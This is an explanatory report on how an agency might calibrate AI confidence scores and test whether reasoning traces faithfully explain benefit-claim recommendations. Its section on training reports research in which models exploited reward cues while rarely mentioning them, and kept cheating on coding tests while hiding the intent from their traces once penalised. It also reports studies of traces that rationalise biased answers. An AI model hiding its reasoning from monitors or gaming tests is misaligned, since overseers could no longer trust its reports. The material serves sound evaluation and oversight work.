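Kalai and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, blame the second problem largely on how the field grades models. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for "I don't know". A model with a 20 percent chance of being right scores 0.2 points on average if it guesses and zero if it answers "I don't know", so developers who compete on these benchmarks end up with models that guess.

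The proposed remedy is to state a confidence target *t* in each question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. With a target of 0.9, the penalty is 9 points. At 80 percent confidence, a model's expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 9 = −1 point, so it should abstain. At 95 percent, the expected score is half a point, so it should answer. This scoring rewards a model for abstaining when its confidence is below the target, but a caseworker would still want a confidence score for each answer it gives.

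Damani and colleagues had already tried rewarding the number itself. Their model states an answer and a confidence *q*, and the reward is

1 − (*q* − 1)² if the answer is right, and −*q*² if it is wrong

Suppose the best available answer has a 60 percent chance of being right. A model that gives this answer scores 0.20 on average if it states 100 percent confidence and 0.36, the highest possible average, if it states 60 percent. It can't gain by giving a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence, because that scores 0. With a logarithmic penalty instead of the squared one, stating 60 percent would score about −0.07 on average, so the deliberately wrong answer would score higher.

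On the questions used in training, this method cut the calibration error from 0.37 to 0.03 and left accuracy almost unchanged at 62 percent. On other datasets the error fell from 0.46 to 0.21, which is still too high for a benefits agency. The experiments used a small model with about 7 billion weights.

Researchers have since extended the idea. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence the model states during its reasoning. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) drops reinforcement learning when the right label is known and instead trains the probabilities directly with a rule that penalises miscalibration. This method would suit an agency with thousands of decided claims and a short list of possible outcomes.

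Studies disagree on whether reasoning improves calibration. Michael and colleagues found that reasoning models had an average calibration error of 0.04 on the life-expectancy test, compared with 0.15 for the other models. *Calibration Drift Under Reasoning* (2026) reports that larger reasoning budgets cause overconfidence. Deployers should test calibration at the reasoning setting they will use.

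### Which providers expose token probabilities

Most evidence on access comes from developers' forums and technical documentation, and it can go out of date within weeks.

OpenAI does not return token probabilities for its reasoning models, according to an error message in the forum thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*. The restriction began with o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, according to a reply in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?*. A user in *GPT-5.1/5.2* got probabilities from those two models by turning reasoning off, but not when the output had to follow a fixed format. The agency would probably want both reasoning and a fixed format.

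Google introduced token probabilities for Gemini on its Vertex AI platform in July 2025 (Dong, 2025, *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*). A developer later reported in *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* that requests for them to Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro had worked until that day and then returned an error. J_Kvt reports in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models* that Gemini 3.6 Flash also lacks them.

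DeepSeek's older reasoning model returns an error when asked for token probabilities, according to DeepSeek's *Reasoning Model*. *Thinking Mode*, DeepSeek's page for the newer V4 models, does not list them among the unsupported settings, so they may be available. One test request would show whether they are. The agency should ask Anthropic, or any other provider, whether it offers token probabilities before designing a system that depends on them.

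An agency that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can read the model's token probabilities and internal states, and no provider can withdraw that access. For most other reasoning models, the agency should plan to use the model's stated confidence, the agreement among its answers, or a predictor of correctness that uses only the text.

### Calibrating the score on the deployer's own cases

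Whichever signal the agency uses, it has to find out what each value means for its own claims:

1. Collect about 2,000 recent claims and have senior caseworkers decide them afresh, without seeing the system's recommendation. Include hard claims and enough from each group that matters, such as psychiatric claims.
2. Run the system on every claim with the same model version, instructions and settings as in live use. Record every available signal, such as stated confidence and the number of runs out of ten that agree.
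3. Use half of the claims to work out how often the system is right at each value of the signal. A simple table may be enough.
4. Check that table on the other half, overall and for each group.
5. Plant faults that should mislead every run, such as a missing letter, and count how many still produce full agreement. These need separate checks on the file.

For agreement across ten runs, step 3 might produce this invented table from 1,000 claims:

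| Runs giving the majority recommendation | Claims | Right | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 600 | 528 | 88% |
| 8 or 9 | 250 | 185 | 74% |
| 7 or fewer | 150 | 81 | 54% |

When all ten runs agree, the screen should show 88 percent, not 100. The margin of error is about 3 points for that row and 8 points for the last row. All ten runs agreed on 72 of the 206 errors, so reviewing only the disputed claims would miss about a third of the errors.

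If a signal hardly varies, recalibration can't make it useful, so the agency should use another signal or combine several in a small predictor trained on the same claims.

The agency must repeat the work after every model update, because a correction fitted to one model could be wrong for the next. A newer model can be more accurate but worse calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench* (July 2026), accuracy rose from 67 percent for Claude Opus 4.1 to 75 percent for Opus 4.5, but calibration error also rose, from 0.124 to 0.141. It then fell to 0.069 for Opus 4.6.

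Repeating the test costs much less than the first round because the agency can reuse the senior caseworkers' decisions. These record the right outcome for each claim, whichever model is being tested. The agency can add recent claims and remove those decided under old rules. Its contract should require the provider to give notice of updates and keep the old version available until the new table is ready. If the provider changes the model without notice, the agency should take the score off the screen until it has repeated the test.

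## Obtaining a reasoning trace and testing whether it is faithful

A calibrated confidence score shows a caseworker how often recommendations like this one are right, but not what this one is based on. The *reasoning trace*, the text a language model writes before its answer, might show that. The agency may not be able to get the trace, since the largest providers now return a summary at most. If it gets the full text, it still has to test whether the text reports what caused the recommendation.

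### How a trace can carry the computation or be bypassed

A model can use its trace as scratch paper. When it multiplies two long numbers, for example, it can write down an intermediate result and use it later. Changing that result would usually change the final answer, because the model computes the answer from what it wrote in the trace.

The model still has access to the file while it writes, though. When it computes the recommendation on a benefit claim, it draws on both the sixty pages and its own reasoning. The earlier refusal on the cover sheet could therefore push it towards "refuse" directly, whatever the reasoning trace contains.

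Both can happen in one answer. A document can also influence which evidence the trace discusses without being mentioned in it. Suppose the earlier refusal on the cover sheet makes the model more likely to write about the physiotherapist's March assessment than about the consultant's September letter. Every sentence it writes about March is true, and its own refusal follows from those sentences. But the trace never mentions the cover sheet, which influenced the choice of evidence.

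Newer models can solve harder problems without writing any reasoning, so their answers may depend less on the trace than older models' answers did.

### What deployers receive

Anthropic doesn't give access to the raw reasoning trace under any setting, according to *Thinking*, its documentation page for current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5. OpenAI doesn't expose the raw text either, according to its documentation for reasoning models, including GPT-6.2 Astra. Google's *Gemini thinking*, which covers Gemini 4 Argon, describes only summaries and an encrypted record of the reasoning.

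A deployer that runs a model with downloadable weights on its own computers can read everything the model writes, including its raw reasoning trace. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025) confirms this for the company's downloadable models, but advises against showing the raw trace to end users because it may contain harmful content or reveal the developer's instructions.

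| Provider or model | By default | On request |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, current models | An empty field | A summary by a different model |
| OpenAI, hosted models | No reasoning text | A summary, on models that support it; the deployer may first have to verify its organisation |
| Google, Gemini models | The final output only | A summary, which may be empty if the request was simple |
| OpenAI, gpt-oss | The full trace | A summary, if the deployer builds a tool to write one |

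A summary is easier to read than a full trace. According to OpenAI, a model may produce from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens, and no caseworker with twenty minutes could read the longer traces. Anthropic states that its summaries preserve the key ideas, but one sentence about a cover sheet in a 20,000-token trace might not count as one. If the summary doesn't mention the earlier refusal, the agency can't tell whether the model or the summariser left it out. The summariser may also filter the text, as it does in OpenAI's own products, where it reviews the reasoning and blocks harmful content.

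The agency also can't experiment by editing the summary, because Anthropic's reasoning model never receives it and the edit would have no effect on the answer. The encrypted record goes back to the model in later requests, but the deployer can't read it and has to return it unchanged. Most of the tests below therefore need a model with downloadable weights. With a hosted model, the agency can only plant a cue and check whether the summary mentions it.

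Asking the model to write out its reasoning in the answer is not a reliable way around this, since Anthropic warns that its newer models may refuse. The agency can still ask for reasons with each recommendation, but those reasons are a separate explanation and may leave out things that were in the trace.

### Planting a cue

The most common test adds something to the question that should not affect the answer, and checks whether the trace mentions it:

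1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a different answer, such as a line stating that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the answer in the cue.
4. Count how many of those traces mention the cue. This share is the *admission rate*.

Turpin and colleagues introduced the method in 2023, on models that are now obsolete. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that Turpin's team attributed answers to authority figures or arranged the example questions so that the right answers formed a pattern. The models followed these cues but never mentioned them in their explanations.

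Chen and colleagues (2025) applied the test to models trained to reason at length. They used six types of cue, including a user's opinion, hidden data about the question and information the model was not authorized to use. The cue appeared in the trace in about 25 percent of the cases where it changed Claude 3.7 Sonnet's answer, and in 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Traces that left out the cue were longer on average than those that mentioned it, so a trace's length is not evidence that it is faithful.

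Later papers repeated the test on other models. Young used the same six types of cue on 12 models with downloadable weights. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a cue and once with each type, and the cues changed 10,276 answers. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (Jia, Benton and Easley, 2026) compared two smaller models on graduate-level science questions. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (Mehta, 2026) tested 11 models in December 2025, with cues that always pointed to a wrong answer.

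| Source | Model | Cases counted | Share that mention the cue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Answer changed | 25% |
| Chen and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1 | Answer changed | 39% |
| Young | Seed-1.6-Flash (lowest of 12) | Answer changed | 39.7% |
| Young | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale (highest of 12) | Answer changed | 89.9% |
| Jia and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B | Answer changed | 54.3% |
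| Jia and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | Answer changed | 89.4% |
| Mehta | GPT-5.2 (lowest of 11) | All questions with a cue | 2.0% |
| Mehta | All 11 models together | All questions with a cue | 20.7% |

The 2025 figures don't hold for every model. In Young's results, model family and training method predicted the rate better than model size did. Mehta's figures look much worse, but they include questions on which the cue didn't influence the model, where there is little reason for the output to mention it. They also cover only the text Mehta could see, which for GPT-5.2 excludes the raw trace.

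How often a model mentions a cue also depends on the cue. In Young's test, the models mentioned a user's opinion 53.9 percent of the time, one of the lowest rates. A note that another officer refused the claim is a similar cue. Young also cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. An agency that tests only with an outrageous cue could therefore overestimate how faithful the model's reasoning traces are.

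Deciding what counts as a mention is difficult. Young reports that three automatic methods, applied to the same 10,276 cases, gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. For cues based on a user's opinion, some of these methods agreed barely more often than chance. A ten-point difference between two models may therefore come from the scoring.

In Young's results, a keyword search found the cue in about 87.5 percent of the traces but only 28.6 percent of the answers. Keywords can't show that a model treated the cue as a reason, so 87.5 percent probably overstates how often the traces present it as one. Even so, a caseworker who sees only the final explanation would miss most of these mentions.

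Mehta tried two simple remedies. Telling the models that someone was monitoring their reasoning made no significant difference. Instructing them to look for hints and report them raised the reporting rate to 100 percent, but the models also reported hints in 68.2 percent of questions that contained none. The instruction also cut accuracy by 15.9 percentage points and made the models more likely to follow the misleading cues. Both the 100 percent and the 68.2 percent could be too high, because the scoring software searched for words such as "hint" and "notice" and may have counted "I notice no hints" as reporting one.

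Mehta then asked the models whether they had noticed a hint, and in the ordinary condition they said yes 99.4 percent of the time. Mehta concludes that the models had seen the hints but did not mention them. However, these replies are weak evidence of what happened when the models first answered, because the question itself suggests that there was a hint and the models can reread the original text before replying.

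### Altering or cutting the trace

Other tests check whether the answer depends on the trace. An engineer changes the text and lets the model continue from there. In the benefit case, the engineer could replace "200 metres" in the reasoning with "20 metres". Under the 50-metre rule, the recommendation should then become "grant". The engineer could also cut the trace after two paragraphs and make the model answer immediately. If it still recommends refusal, that result didn't depend on the rest of the trace.

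Lanham and colleagues tested whether the reasoning traces of earlier Claude models were faithful by cutting the traces short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. According to Young's summary, how much the answers depended on the trace varied substantially between tasks. A deployer handling benefit claims can therefore learn little from a provider's result on mathematics.

Either result can be ambiguous. If the recommendation stays the same after the change to "20 metres", the model may have ignored its reasoning, or it may have gone back to the file and corrected the figure, as a careful caseworker would. If the recommendation changes after a cut, the missing paragraphs may have mattered, or the broken text may have disrupted the model's processing. The engineer can reduce this second ambiguity by also making harmless changes, such as rewording a sentence, and checking that the recommendation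 stays the same.

### Whether an omission makes a trace unfaithful

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object to how researchers interpret the results of tests that use planted cues. They argue that a model's computation is spread over a huge number of simultaneous operations, so any readable account of it has to leave things out. A trace that omits the cue may be incomplete but still correctly report other causes of the answer.

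They first reproduced the usual result with three small models of 3 to 8 billion weights. In every setting, at least 80 percent of the traces failed to mention a cue that had changed the answer. They then applied other tests to the traces that had failed:

- They replaced the whole trace with three dots. In many settings, this changed the answer in more than 20 percent of cases, and in one setting in 60 percent. The answers in those cases depended on the trace.
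- They adjusted the model's weights to make it unlearn one reasoning step at a time, and then asked the question again without a trace. For one model, at least half of the traces they could test contained a step whose removal changed the answer.
- They generated up to 128 traces per question and estimated the chance that at least one in *k* would mention the cue. With the professor's opinion as the cue, the chance reached nearly 90 percent for one model at *k* = 16. It stayed below 50 percent for the other two.

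The results show that a missing cue doesn't prove the whole trace irrelevant, but they are less reassuring about what a reader can learn from the trace. A trace passes the unlearning test if any one of its steps matters, which is a low bar for a long text. The figure of nearly 90 percent is for sixteen traces taken together, but a caseworker reads only one. If each trace has a 13 percent chance of mentioning the cue, the chance that at least one of sixteen does so is already 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89 percent.

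Zaman and Srivastava reply to this last point that generating more traces did not help with every cue. When the cue was hidden data or a visual mark on the right answer, the extra traces hardly ever mentioned it. They treat this contrast between cues as a way to tell incomplete traces from unfaithful ones. Their own measure therefore gives little support to the view that traces omitting these two less obvious types of cue are merely incomplete.

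They also found that a cue can influence the answer partly through a trace that doesn't mention it, which is evidence against the view that traces are only added to a finished answer. The benefit example fits this pattern because an earlier refusal leads the model to write only about the March assessment. The trace is a cause of the recommendation, but the caseworker can't tell from it why the September letter is missing.

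### Rerunning from each step

Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, measured the effect of each step without planting or altering anything. They stopped a trace after a given step, had the model finish it 50 times, and counted how often it reached its original answer. They repeated this for every step. The importance of a step is

*A* = *Q* − *V*

where *V* is the probability of the original answer before the step and *Q* is the probability after it.

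In one geometry problem, the model wrote two similar sentences at different points, both suggesting that it might have made a mistake. A reader could hardly have guessed which one affected the answer. The sentence about the general setup did not change the probability of the final answer, while the one about the coordinates of a particular point led the model to find a wrong sign and raised the probability from about 52 to 94 percent.

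With 50 reruns, each probability has a margin of error of up to 14 points, so a small change between two neighbouring steps could easily be due to chance. Du and colleagues therefore looked for lasting shifts across the whole trace. They called a step consequential if there was at least a 95 percent probability that it had moved the result by more than 10 points. Such steps were fairly rare.

They then asked language models to read the traces and pick out the consequential steps. The more capable models beat a simple baseline but scored well below the maximum that the noise in the measurements allowed. A model trained specially for the task came close to that maximum on traces that ended in a wrong answer, but remained far below it on traces that ended in a right answer.

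The experiments used mathematics problems and small Qwen3 models, and the judges were language models. A caseworker who knows the benefit rules might do better on a claim than a language model did on geometry. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the most emphatic paragraph in a trace decided the case.

A step with no measured effect may still be necessary, because the test only finds points where the outcome could have gone another way. If the model nearly always writes "the limit is 50 metres" at some point, rerunning it from just before that sentence will produce the same sentence again, and the measured effect will be close to zero even if the answer depends on that limit.

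The agency can use those points to choose which paragraphs of the trace to compare with the file. If the share of reruns that end in refusal jumps from 40 to 90 percent after the paragraph on the March assessment, the agency would check that paragraph. A trace of 20 paragraphs would take about 1,000 reruns, so the agency would reserve the test for a sample of claims or a disputed case.

### Following information from the file to the answer

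To find out whether the cover sheet acts through the trace or around it, an engineer can combine files and traces from different runs. The model writes 50 traces with the cover sheet in the file and 50 without it. The engineer cuts every trace just before it states a conclusion, gives each one back to the model with both versions of the file, and records the recommendations. These figures are invented:

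| Share of recommendations to refuse | Traces written with the cover sheet | Traces written without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cover sheet in the file | 80% | 32% |
| Cover sheet removed | 68% | 20% |

The cover sheet raises the refusal rate from 20 to 80 percent, an increase of 60 percentage points. With the sheet removed but the traces it produced kept, the rate is 68 percent, so 48 of those points come through the traces. With the sheet present but traces written without it, the rate is 32 percent, so the other 12 points come from the sheet directly. Real figures rarely add up this neatly, because the two effects can strengthen or weaken each other. This comparison is a simple form of *causal mediation analysis*, which Zaman and Srivastava used to show that a cue can act through a trace that doesn't mention it.

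Cutting the trace before its conclusion is essential. If the trace already stated the conclusion, it would almost entirely determine the recommendation, and nearly the whole effect would seem to pass through the text.

Jia and colleagues turned the same idea into measures that need no planted cue. They write *P* for the prompt, *C* for the trace and *A* for the answer, and require three things of a faithful trace:

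- Sufficiency: *H*(*A* | *C*) is low. Someone who reads only the trace has little uncertainty about the answer. *H* is entropy, the measure of spread that also appears in semantic entropy.
- Completeness: *I*(*P*; *A* | *C*) is close to zero. Once the trace is known, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer.
- Necessity: changing the trace changes the answer.

They measured the last two in two ways. One was to block the model's access to the prompt or the trace while it computed the answer, and the other was to calculate how sensitive the answer was to small changes in each. They checked the measures on the two models in their planted-cue test. Qwen3-8B, which had the higher admission rate, also scored better on sufficiency and on both sensitivity measures, but one of the blocking measures ranked the two models in the wrong order.

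This is weak support, because with only two models to rank, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would get the order right half the time. A trace that ends by stating its conclusion will also score well on sufficiency and completeness almost automatically, even if the cover sheet led the model to that conclusion. The measures detect information that bypasses the trace, but they can miss a bias in the trace itself.

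### How training changes what traces contain

Developers train reasoning models largely by rewarding right answers, which alone does little to encourage a model to report everything that influenced it. Young reports that Chen and colleagues found such training at first made models admit these influences more often, but only modestly, and the improvement then levelled off. When models could earn the reward by exploiting a cue, they learned to do so but mentioned it in fewer than 2 percent of their traces.

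Penalising a model for what it writes in its reasoning trace can make the trace less reliable. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks and penalised it when its trace revealed an intention to cheat on the tests. The stated intention largely disappeared from the traces, but the model went on cheating, so anyone who judged it by its traces would have thought it had mostly stopped. Baker and colleagues therefore advise developers not to put strong pressure of this kind directly on the trace.

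Zaman and Srivastava warn that developers who optimise for admission rates may get models that mention cues more often without reporting their other reasons any better. Mehta's false reports suggest that a caseworker could then see a warning about the earlier refusal on every file, including those where the refusal had no effect.

Jia and colleagues instead changed how the model learns. In one version, they blocked the direct connection from the prompt to the answer while updating the weights, so that the model had to learn to rely on its trace. They tried this and three related methods on models with 1 to 12 billion weights. In one task, repairing faulty code, a model can cheat by listing the expected results of the visible tests while its trace describes a search for the bug. The methods made such cheating more visible in the traces. It is unknown whether they work on much larger models.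 A deployer can't apply them to a hosted model, but it can ask the provider whether any part of training rewarded or penalised the content of the traces.

### A test for the agency

The agency can run the planted-cue test on its own claims, with the cue it has most reason to worry about:

1. Choose 300 past claims whose files record no earlier refusal. Run each one and store the recommendation and the trace.
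2. Add the note "a previous officer refused" to each file and run it again with the same model version and settings.
3. Run the original files a second time without the note, to see how many recommendations change by chance.
4. Have two people independently read the trace of every recommendation that changed to refusal after the note was added, and mark whether it mentions the note.

Suppose the system recommends granting 200 of the 300 claims in the first run. Adding the note changes 60 of those recommendations to refusals, and 15 of the 60 traces mention the note. The admission rate is 15/60, or 25 percent. With so few cases, the true rate could be between about 16 and 37 percent.

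Now suppose that 18 of the 200 claims also change to refusal in the plain rerun. Chance then explains about 18 of the 60 changes, and the note explains about 42. A faithful trace need not mention a note that made no difference, so the 25 percent may understate how often the traces mention the note when it did affect the decision. If all 15 mentions come from the 42 claims that the note affected, the rate is 15/42, or about 36 percent.

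The agency can identify those claims by running each of the 60 ten more times with the note and ten times without it, 1,200 runs in all. If refusals rise from one in ten without the note to nine in ten with it, the note almost certainly affected the claim, but it may not have if they rise only from four to five. Testing a harmless note of similar length, such as "a previous officer updated the address", would show whether any added line changes the system's decisions.

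The readers should also check the 140 claims that stayed at "grant" despite the note. If 35 of those traces mention it, the share is again 25 percent, so a mention doesn't indicate that the note affected the result. They should separate traces that treat the note as a reason from those that only list it among the documents. Where the note changed the recommendation, a trace that calls the earlier refusal irrelevant is more misleading than one that leaves it out.

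With a hosted model, the agency has to run the test on summaries of the reasoning, so the result combines omissions by the model and the summariser. That is still the right figure if caseworkers will read the same summaries, because it measures how often the text they see would reveal the note's influence. Here, caseworkers would have seen no sign of the note for 45 of the 60 changed recommendations.

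Even if the traces usually disclose the influence of this note, they may not disclose the influence of other facts. The agency should repeat the test with other facts that must not affect the decision, such as the claimant's nationality. It should also repeat the test after every model update, since a change in training can alter what the traces contain. The agency can act on the result without waiting for better traces. The note changed about 42 of 200 recommendations from "grant" to "refuse", which is unacceptable even if every trace mentions its influence. If the rules give an earlier refusal no weight, the agency should remove the cover sheet from the file before the model receives it.

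## Deciding whether a reasoning trace is an adequate explanation

If only a quarter of the affected traces mention the earlier refusal, the agency can't use its traces to tell claimants why the system recommended refusal. It might still use them to draft a decision letter or to pick out claims for a second look, because neither use requires a trace to report every cause. Whether a trace is adequate depends on which of these claims someone wants it to support:

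| Claim | Example from the benefit case | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | "The system recommended refusal because the physiotherapist measured 200 metres" | The stated facts produced the recommendation, and no important cause is missing |
| Argument | "The rule and the evidence justify refusal" | The facts and the rule are right, the conclusion follows, and no contrary evidence goes unanswered |
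| Warning | "The trace gives the earlier refusal as a reason, so someone should check this claim" | Such remarks are more common when something has gone wrong |

If the consultant had never written the September letter, the page of reasoning would be a good argument for refusal, even if the cover sheet had caused the recommendation. A trace that read "A previous officer refused, so refuse" would be a terrible argument, but it might report the cause accurately and so give the reader an excellent warning about the recommendation.

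### The case against relying on the trace alone

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that a trace is not enough to explain an output without further checks. By an explanation they mean an account of why and how the model produced the output, so their target is the claim about cause. They set four conditions for a faithful trace:

- Causal relevance: each step matters to the conclusion. If someone can reverse a step and still get the same answer, the step is irrelevant.
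- Causal dependence: the model reaches the conclusion because of the stated steps, not for some unstated reason.
- Completeness: the trace discloses every critical cause, though not every internal computation.
- Soundness: the reasoning follows proper standards, such as logic and the applicable law.

An engineer could test the page of reasoning in the benefit case like this, with invented results:

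| Condition | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Causal relevance | Change "200 metres" in the trace to "20 metres" | The recommendation changes to "grant", so the trace passes |
| Causal dependence | Delete the cover sheet and keep everything else | The recommendation changes to "grant", so the stated reasons were not enough to produce the refusal |
| Completeness | Look for the earlier refusal in the trace | It is missing |
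| Soundness | Compare the argument with the whole file | The argument ignores newer evidence |

The September letter's absence from the trace counts here against soundness, not completeness. If the model disregarded the letter, the letter did not cause the recommendation, so a complete list of causes would leave it out. A trace could therefore report every cause correctly and still omit the evidence that matters most to the claimant.

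Barez and colleagues call all four conditions, including soundness, jointly necessary, but they also write that soundness is not a strict requirement, since a model can itself reason badly. The second position makes more sense for a deployer, because an agency whose model reasons badly needs a trace that shows the bad reasoning.

Some unfaithful traces are still useful. Barez and colleagues describe a model that calculates one side of a triangle as 16, then uses the correct value of 13 without comment. The answer is right, and a careful reader will spot the inconsistency. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using stored patterns for numbers of about that size, but described the carrying method taught in schools. Barez and colleagues treat this kind of explanation as incomplete and potentially useful once someone has validated it, although only someone with access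 to the model's internals can detect the shortcut. They reserve the term "actively misleading" for traces that rationalise an answer produced by a bias, as in the benefit case.

### How often researchers rely on traces

Barez and colleagues also surveyed 1,000 research papers, dated from April 2024 to June 2025, whose abstracts mention chain-of-thought reasoning. They used GPT-4o to identify, from excerpts, which of each paper's claims would fail if traces did not reflect the model's computation. In 21.7 percent of the papers, a method or safety argument depended on faithful traces. A further 15.2 percent presented traces to readers as explanations but based no method or safety argument on them.

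The share was higher in some high-stakes fields. It was 14 of 35 papers in medicine, 14 of 37 on autonomous robots, and 3 of 13 in law and finance. The researchers saw no decline over the period.

The overall figure is probably too high. A person who classified 100 of the papers without seeing GPT-4o's labels disagreed with 10 of the labels that marked a paper as dependent on faithful traces. If GPT-4o gave that label to about 22 of the 100 papers, the same rate as in the full survey, the person rejected nearly half of them. Most of the disputed papers used traces in some technical role, such as a training signal, without claiming that the traces explained anything. The figures for the high-stakes fields are more reliable because the researchers added further checks there, but they cover few papers. The survey covers only research papers, so it doesn't measure how many hospitals rely on traces.

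### The case for a partial account

Barez and colleagues describe a medical example in which an unfaithful explanation can still be useful. A model reaches the right diagnosis by matching the patient to similar cases in its training data, but writes an explanation based on textbook medicine. A doctor can still check that explanation against the patient's results. Barez and colleagues reply that doctors may trust such text too much, and that it can hide systematic errors. Both points are right because they concern different claims. The doctor only needs a sound argument for this diagnosis, but the hospital needs to know how the model actually reached it in order to decide whether the model will work on patients unlike those in its training data.

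Another argument is that a trace must carry real information when the model can't do the task without it. In a 2025 talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, Korbak said that the design of today's language models forces them to write out their reasoning on difficult tasks, and that they struggle to suppress information even when instructed to. Massachusetts General Hospital's *The AI Black Box* (2025) applies the idea to complex diagnoses and calls it "necessity-based transparency". *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (Šekrst, 2026) reviews experiments that partly support it. In these experiments, the trace influenced the answer more when the problem demanded more computation and when developers had trained the model specifically to reason.

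This argument has weakened since 2025, as newer models can solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning. It was never strong for the benefit claim, because a model can work out that 200 is more than 50 without a trace, and an earlier refusal can influence its recommendation without any planning. If the provider allows it, the agency can test how much its model needs the trace by running 1,000 already decided claims with reasoning switched on and then off. If accuracy falls only from 90 to 89 percent, the model can decide nearly all of these claims without a trace.

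A large fall would show that writing the trace helps, but not that its content does. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which models solved more problems after researchers added meaningless filler, such as rows of dots. In others, models trained on corrupted traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones. Some of the benefit may come from the extra computation of producing more tokens.

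The case for traces is strongest when people use them as warnings. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* that reading traces for signs of intended misbehaviour will miss some cases but is promising alongside other safety methods. An invented example shows how lopsided the evidence can be. Suppose 1,000 files contain an earlier refusal, and it changes the recommendation in 100 of them:

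| | Trace gives the earlier refusal as a reason | Trace does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier refusal changed the recommendation | 36 | 64 | 100 |
| Earlier refusal changed nothing | 9 | 891 | 900 |
| Total | 45 | 955 | 1,000 |

Before a caseworker reads the trace, there is a 10 percent chance that the earlier refusal changed the recommendation. That chance rises to 80 percent if the trace gives the refusal as a reason, but falls only to about 7 percent if it does not. A caseworker should therefore act when the trace gives the refusal as a reason, but can infer almost nothing when it doesn't.

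### Comparing traces with officials' reasons

The reasons officials give can also differ from what caused their decisions. Barez and colleagues cite classic psychology experiments in which people gave plausible but wrong explanations of their own choices. Šekrst describes patients whose brain hemispheres had been surgically separated to treat epilepsy. When researchers showed the word "walk" only to a patient's right hemisphere, the patient stood up and walked. The left hemisphere, which controls speech, had not received the instruction but still produced a fluent explanation. If claimants have to accept officials' reasons despite this, it may seem unfair to demand more from a model.

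Barez and colleagues give three replies. One is that training can teach a model to separate its real thoughts from its stated reasons, which people aren't normally trained to do. This is less convincing for public agencies, where staff may learn to write letters that survive an appeal. Another is that people may legitimately inspect a model's internals but not an official's brain. That is true in principle, but an agency that uses a hosted model can't access its internals, and Barez and colleagues concede that current inspection tools don't scale to the most advanced models.

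The best reply is that others can cross-examine a person's reasons against independent evidence. A tribunal can show the caseworker the September letter and ask why they preferred the March assessment. The caseworker has to answer, and may face consequences for lying. Courts can also investigate beyond an institution's stated reasons. *The Black Box is Usually a Choice*, from the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI, describes a dispute over nH Predict, a system linked to refusals of care. In March 2026, a US federal court ordered the insurer UnitedHealth to hand over policies, training materials, employee performance records and details of its internal AI review board.

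Asking a model to defend its trace is a poor substitute, because the reply is more text from the same process. But an engineer can make the model decide the same claim again with one fact changed and no memory of the first decision, which no tribunal can do with an official. *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (Pres, Li and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a model's descriptions of itself by whether they match its behaviour on related cases. For example, the agency can test a model's statement that it would recommend refusal with or without the cover sheet by removing the sheet and running the case again.

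The comparison also depends on what reasons are for. A refusal letter shows the claimant what to dispute, gives an appeal body something to review, and commits the agency to treating similar claims the same way. Reporting what the caseworker was thinking is not its main purpose. *The Phantom Agent* (Gervais and Nay, 2026) makes a related point about intent, arguing that the law has never treated it as a simple report of someone's inner state. Courts infer intent from conduct or impute it in order to allocate responsibility.

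For these purposes, the agency needs a sound argument that it is willing to defend. A caseworker can take one from a trace if they have checked it and reached the same conclusion themselves. If they paste it into the letter after a quick glance, its reasons may have caused neither the model's recommendation nor their own decision.

The cause of a decision still matters when the stated reason may be a pretext. In 2019, the US Supreme Court rejected the Commerce Department's stated reason for adding a citizenship question to the census because the evidence showed it was contrived. A claimant who suspects that nationality or an earlier refusal drove the decision has the same kind of complaint, and a sound argument for refusal does not resolve it. The human comparison therefore justifies using a trace as a draft argument, but not as evidence of what caused the output.

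### Checking reasons without trusting the trace

A caseworker can check much of an argument without knowing how the model produced it. Quotations are the easiest part to check, because ordinary software can confirm that the quoted words appear on the stated page. A person still has to judge whether the passage supports the point and whether anything else in the file contradicts it. The 200 metres measured in March would pass the first two checks, and only a search for contrary evidence would turn up the September letter.

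Outside sources often do not support the claims they are cited for. In medicine, *An automated framework for assessing how well LLMs cite relevant medical references* (Wu et al., 2025) tested seven language models on 800 questions. Depending on the model, between 50 and 90 percent of answers were not fully supported by the sources they cited. Even with web search, about 30 percent of GPT-4o's individual statements lacked support. In law, *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that commercial research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters gave false answers, or cited sources that did not support them, for 17 to 33 percent of questions. A real, correctly formatted citation is therefore weak evidence for the claim it accompanies. Newer systems may do better, so a deployer should measure how often its own system's citations fail to support its claims.

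Software can also redo calculations. If a trace about a loan gives repayments of €1,350 a month as 45 percent of a €3,000 income, the deployer can check the division in a spreadsheet and the income against a payslip.

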